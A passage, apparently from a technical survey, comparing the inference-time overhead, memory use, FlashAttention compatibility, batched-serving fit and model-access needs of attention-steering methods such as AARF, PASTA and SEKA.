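| Llama 3 8B (30 layers) | 8.0 | 31.5 | 2.4 | 5.2 times |

The overhead is so high for Llama 3 8B because the detector monitors more layers and the vocabulary is four times as large. With the smaller sets of layers used for Dolly (AC), the logit lens would add only about 12 to 13 per cent in all three models.

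Elapsed time need not grow this much. When a GPU generates text for one user, it spends most of its time reading weights from memory, not calculating. In 16-bit precision, the weights of Llama 3 8B take up about 16 GB, including 1 GB for the unembedding matrix. If the software performs the 60 conversions one at a time, it may read that matrix 60 times, which is nearly four times as much data as the whole model. But it can read the matrix only once if it saves the 60 states and converts them together at the end of the pass, when the model needs the matrix anyway. At the rated speed of a V100, the GPU Sun and colleagues used, the extra arithmetic would take about half a millisecond, compared with at least 18 milliseconds to read the model's weights.

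Even with batching, the second pass takes about as long as the first because it reads most or all of the weights again. Starting it at the lowest layer that AARF changes can save some time, since everything below that layer stays the same. This could help a lot if AARF changes only late layers, but hardly at all if it changes 30 out of 32. Using the previous token's score to decide whether to intervene at the current one would avoid the second pass, but the intervention would come one token late.

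AARF's extra memory use should be modest. The context score needs the final-layer state of every document token, which adds 8 kilobytes per token in Llama 3 8B, compared with about 131 kilobytes per token for the keys and values the model already stores. The 60 sets of vocabulary scores take another 31 megabytes per user while the detector compares them.

### Compatibility with fast attention software

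Many systems compute attention with fused kernels, GPU programs that combine several steps to avoid moving data in and out of the GPU's main memory. An ordinary implementation calculates the attention weight between every pair of tokens, stores the weights in a table, and then uses them to average the value vectors. FlashAttention, a common fused kernel, works through small blocks and keeps only running totals, so it never stores the full table in main memory. Methods such as PASTA, which edit the table after the softmax, therefore can't make that edit when the system uses FlashAttention.

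Li and colleagues measured the effects with Qwen3 8B on a GH200 GPU, using 100 prompts averaging 4,362 tokens. The memory figures are peak usage for a batch of ten prompts.

| Method | Time per prompt | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.55 s | 27.6 GB |
| PASTA | 1.58 s | 50.8 GB |
| SEKA | 0.58 s | 27.7 GB |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 s | 43.2 GB |

Two copies of one layer's attention table, one from before the edit and one from after, would account for nearly all of PASTA's extra 23 GB of memory. A prompt of 4,362 tokens has 19 million token pairs, and each layer of this model has 32 heads. At two bytes per weight, one layer's table for ten prompts takes up about 12 GB.

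SEKA avoids the table because it changes the keys before the kernel receives them. The kernel then runs as usual but calculates higher scores for the highlighted tokens. AdaSEKA adapts the change to each prompt, which requires extra work before generation. It also needs much more memory, even though it is compatible with FlashAttention.

The conflict is partly a matter of implementation. Multiplying some attention weights by a factor $c$ and rescaling them to sum to one gives the same result as adding $\ln c$ to the corresponding scores before the softmax:

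$$c\,e^{s} = e^{s + \ln c}$$

Some fused kernels accept such additions, so engineers could probably rewrite PASTA to use one. CoDA is harder to adapt because it needs the attention weights themselves to find the most-attended tokens, and kernels such as FlashAttention never store the full table of weights. If Shi and colleagues timed the unmodified models without a fused kernel, CoDA's overhead compared with an optimised system would exceed 17 per cent.

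AARF's scaling does not conflict with the attention kernel, because it multiplies a head's output after the kernel has finished. The detector needs attention weights, but only for the current token and a few heads. Recalculating them for one head and a 2,000-token document takes about 256,000 multiply-adds, which is negligible.

### Serving many users at once

Serving software such as vLLM generates text for many users in one batch, so reading the weights once produces a token for each user. None of the timings above come from such a system, and only the SEKA comparison reports memory use for batches.

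AARF's gate fits this arrangement poorly. If a server handles 32 users at a time and the gate flags 10 per cent of tokens independently, at least one user will need a second pass in 97 per cent of steps. If the others have to wait, almost every step takes about twice as long. Even if the gate flagged only 1 per cent of tokens, more than a quarter of the steps would need a second pass.

The server could instead run a normal and an altered version of every token side by side and keep whichever the gate selects. This avoids the wait but doubles the arithmetic. With enough users, arithmetic replaces memory as the bottleneck, and AARF's logit-lens work for Llama 3 8B would then slow the server far more than it would with a single user.

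### Access to the model

All these methods need access to the model's internals. PASTA needs the least, since it requires the attention weights but not the model's parameters. An interface that only accepts prompts and returns text doesn't provide even the attention weights, so users of closed models can't apply any of these methods unless the provider builds them in.

With open weights, FADE can be a one-time edit to the model file, but AARF needs custom code inside the model. An operator would have to adapt that code to each new model design and keep it working as the Transformers library changes.

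Users without access to the model's internals can still highlight text in the prompt, but this is much less effective. Li and colleagues put asterisks around the new fact in CounterFact prompts, which raised Qwen3 4B's score from 45.0 to 57.7, compared with 99.0 for SEKA. Such markers can also make results worse. When Zhang and colleagues put asterisks around an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format, the share of valid answers from LLaMA 7B fell from 60.0 to 18.6 per cent.
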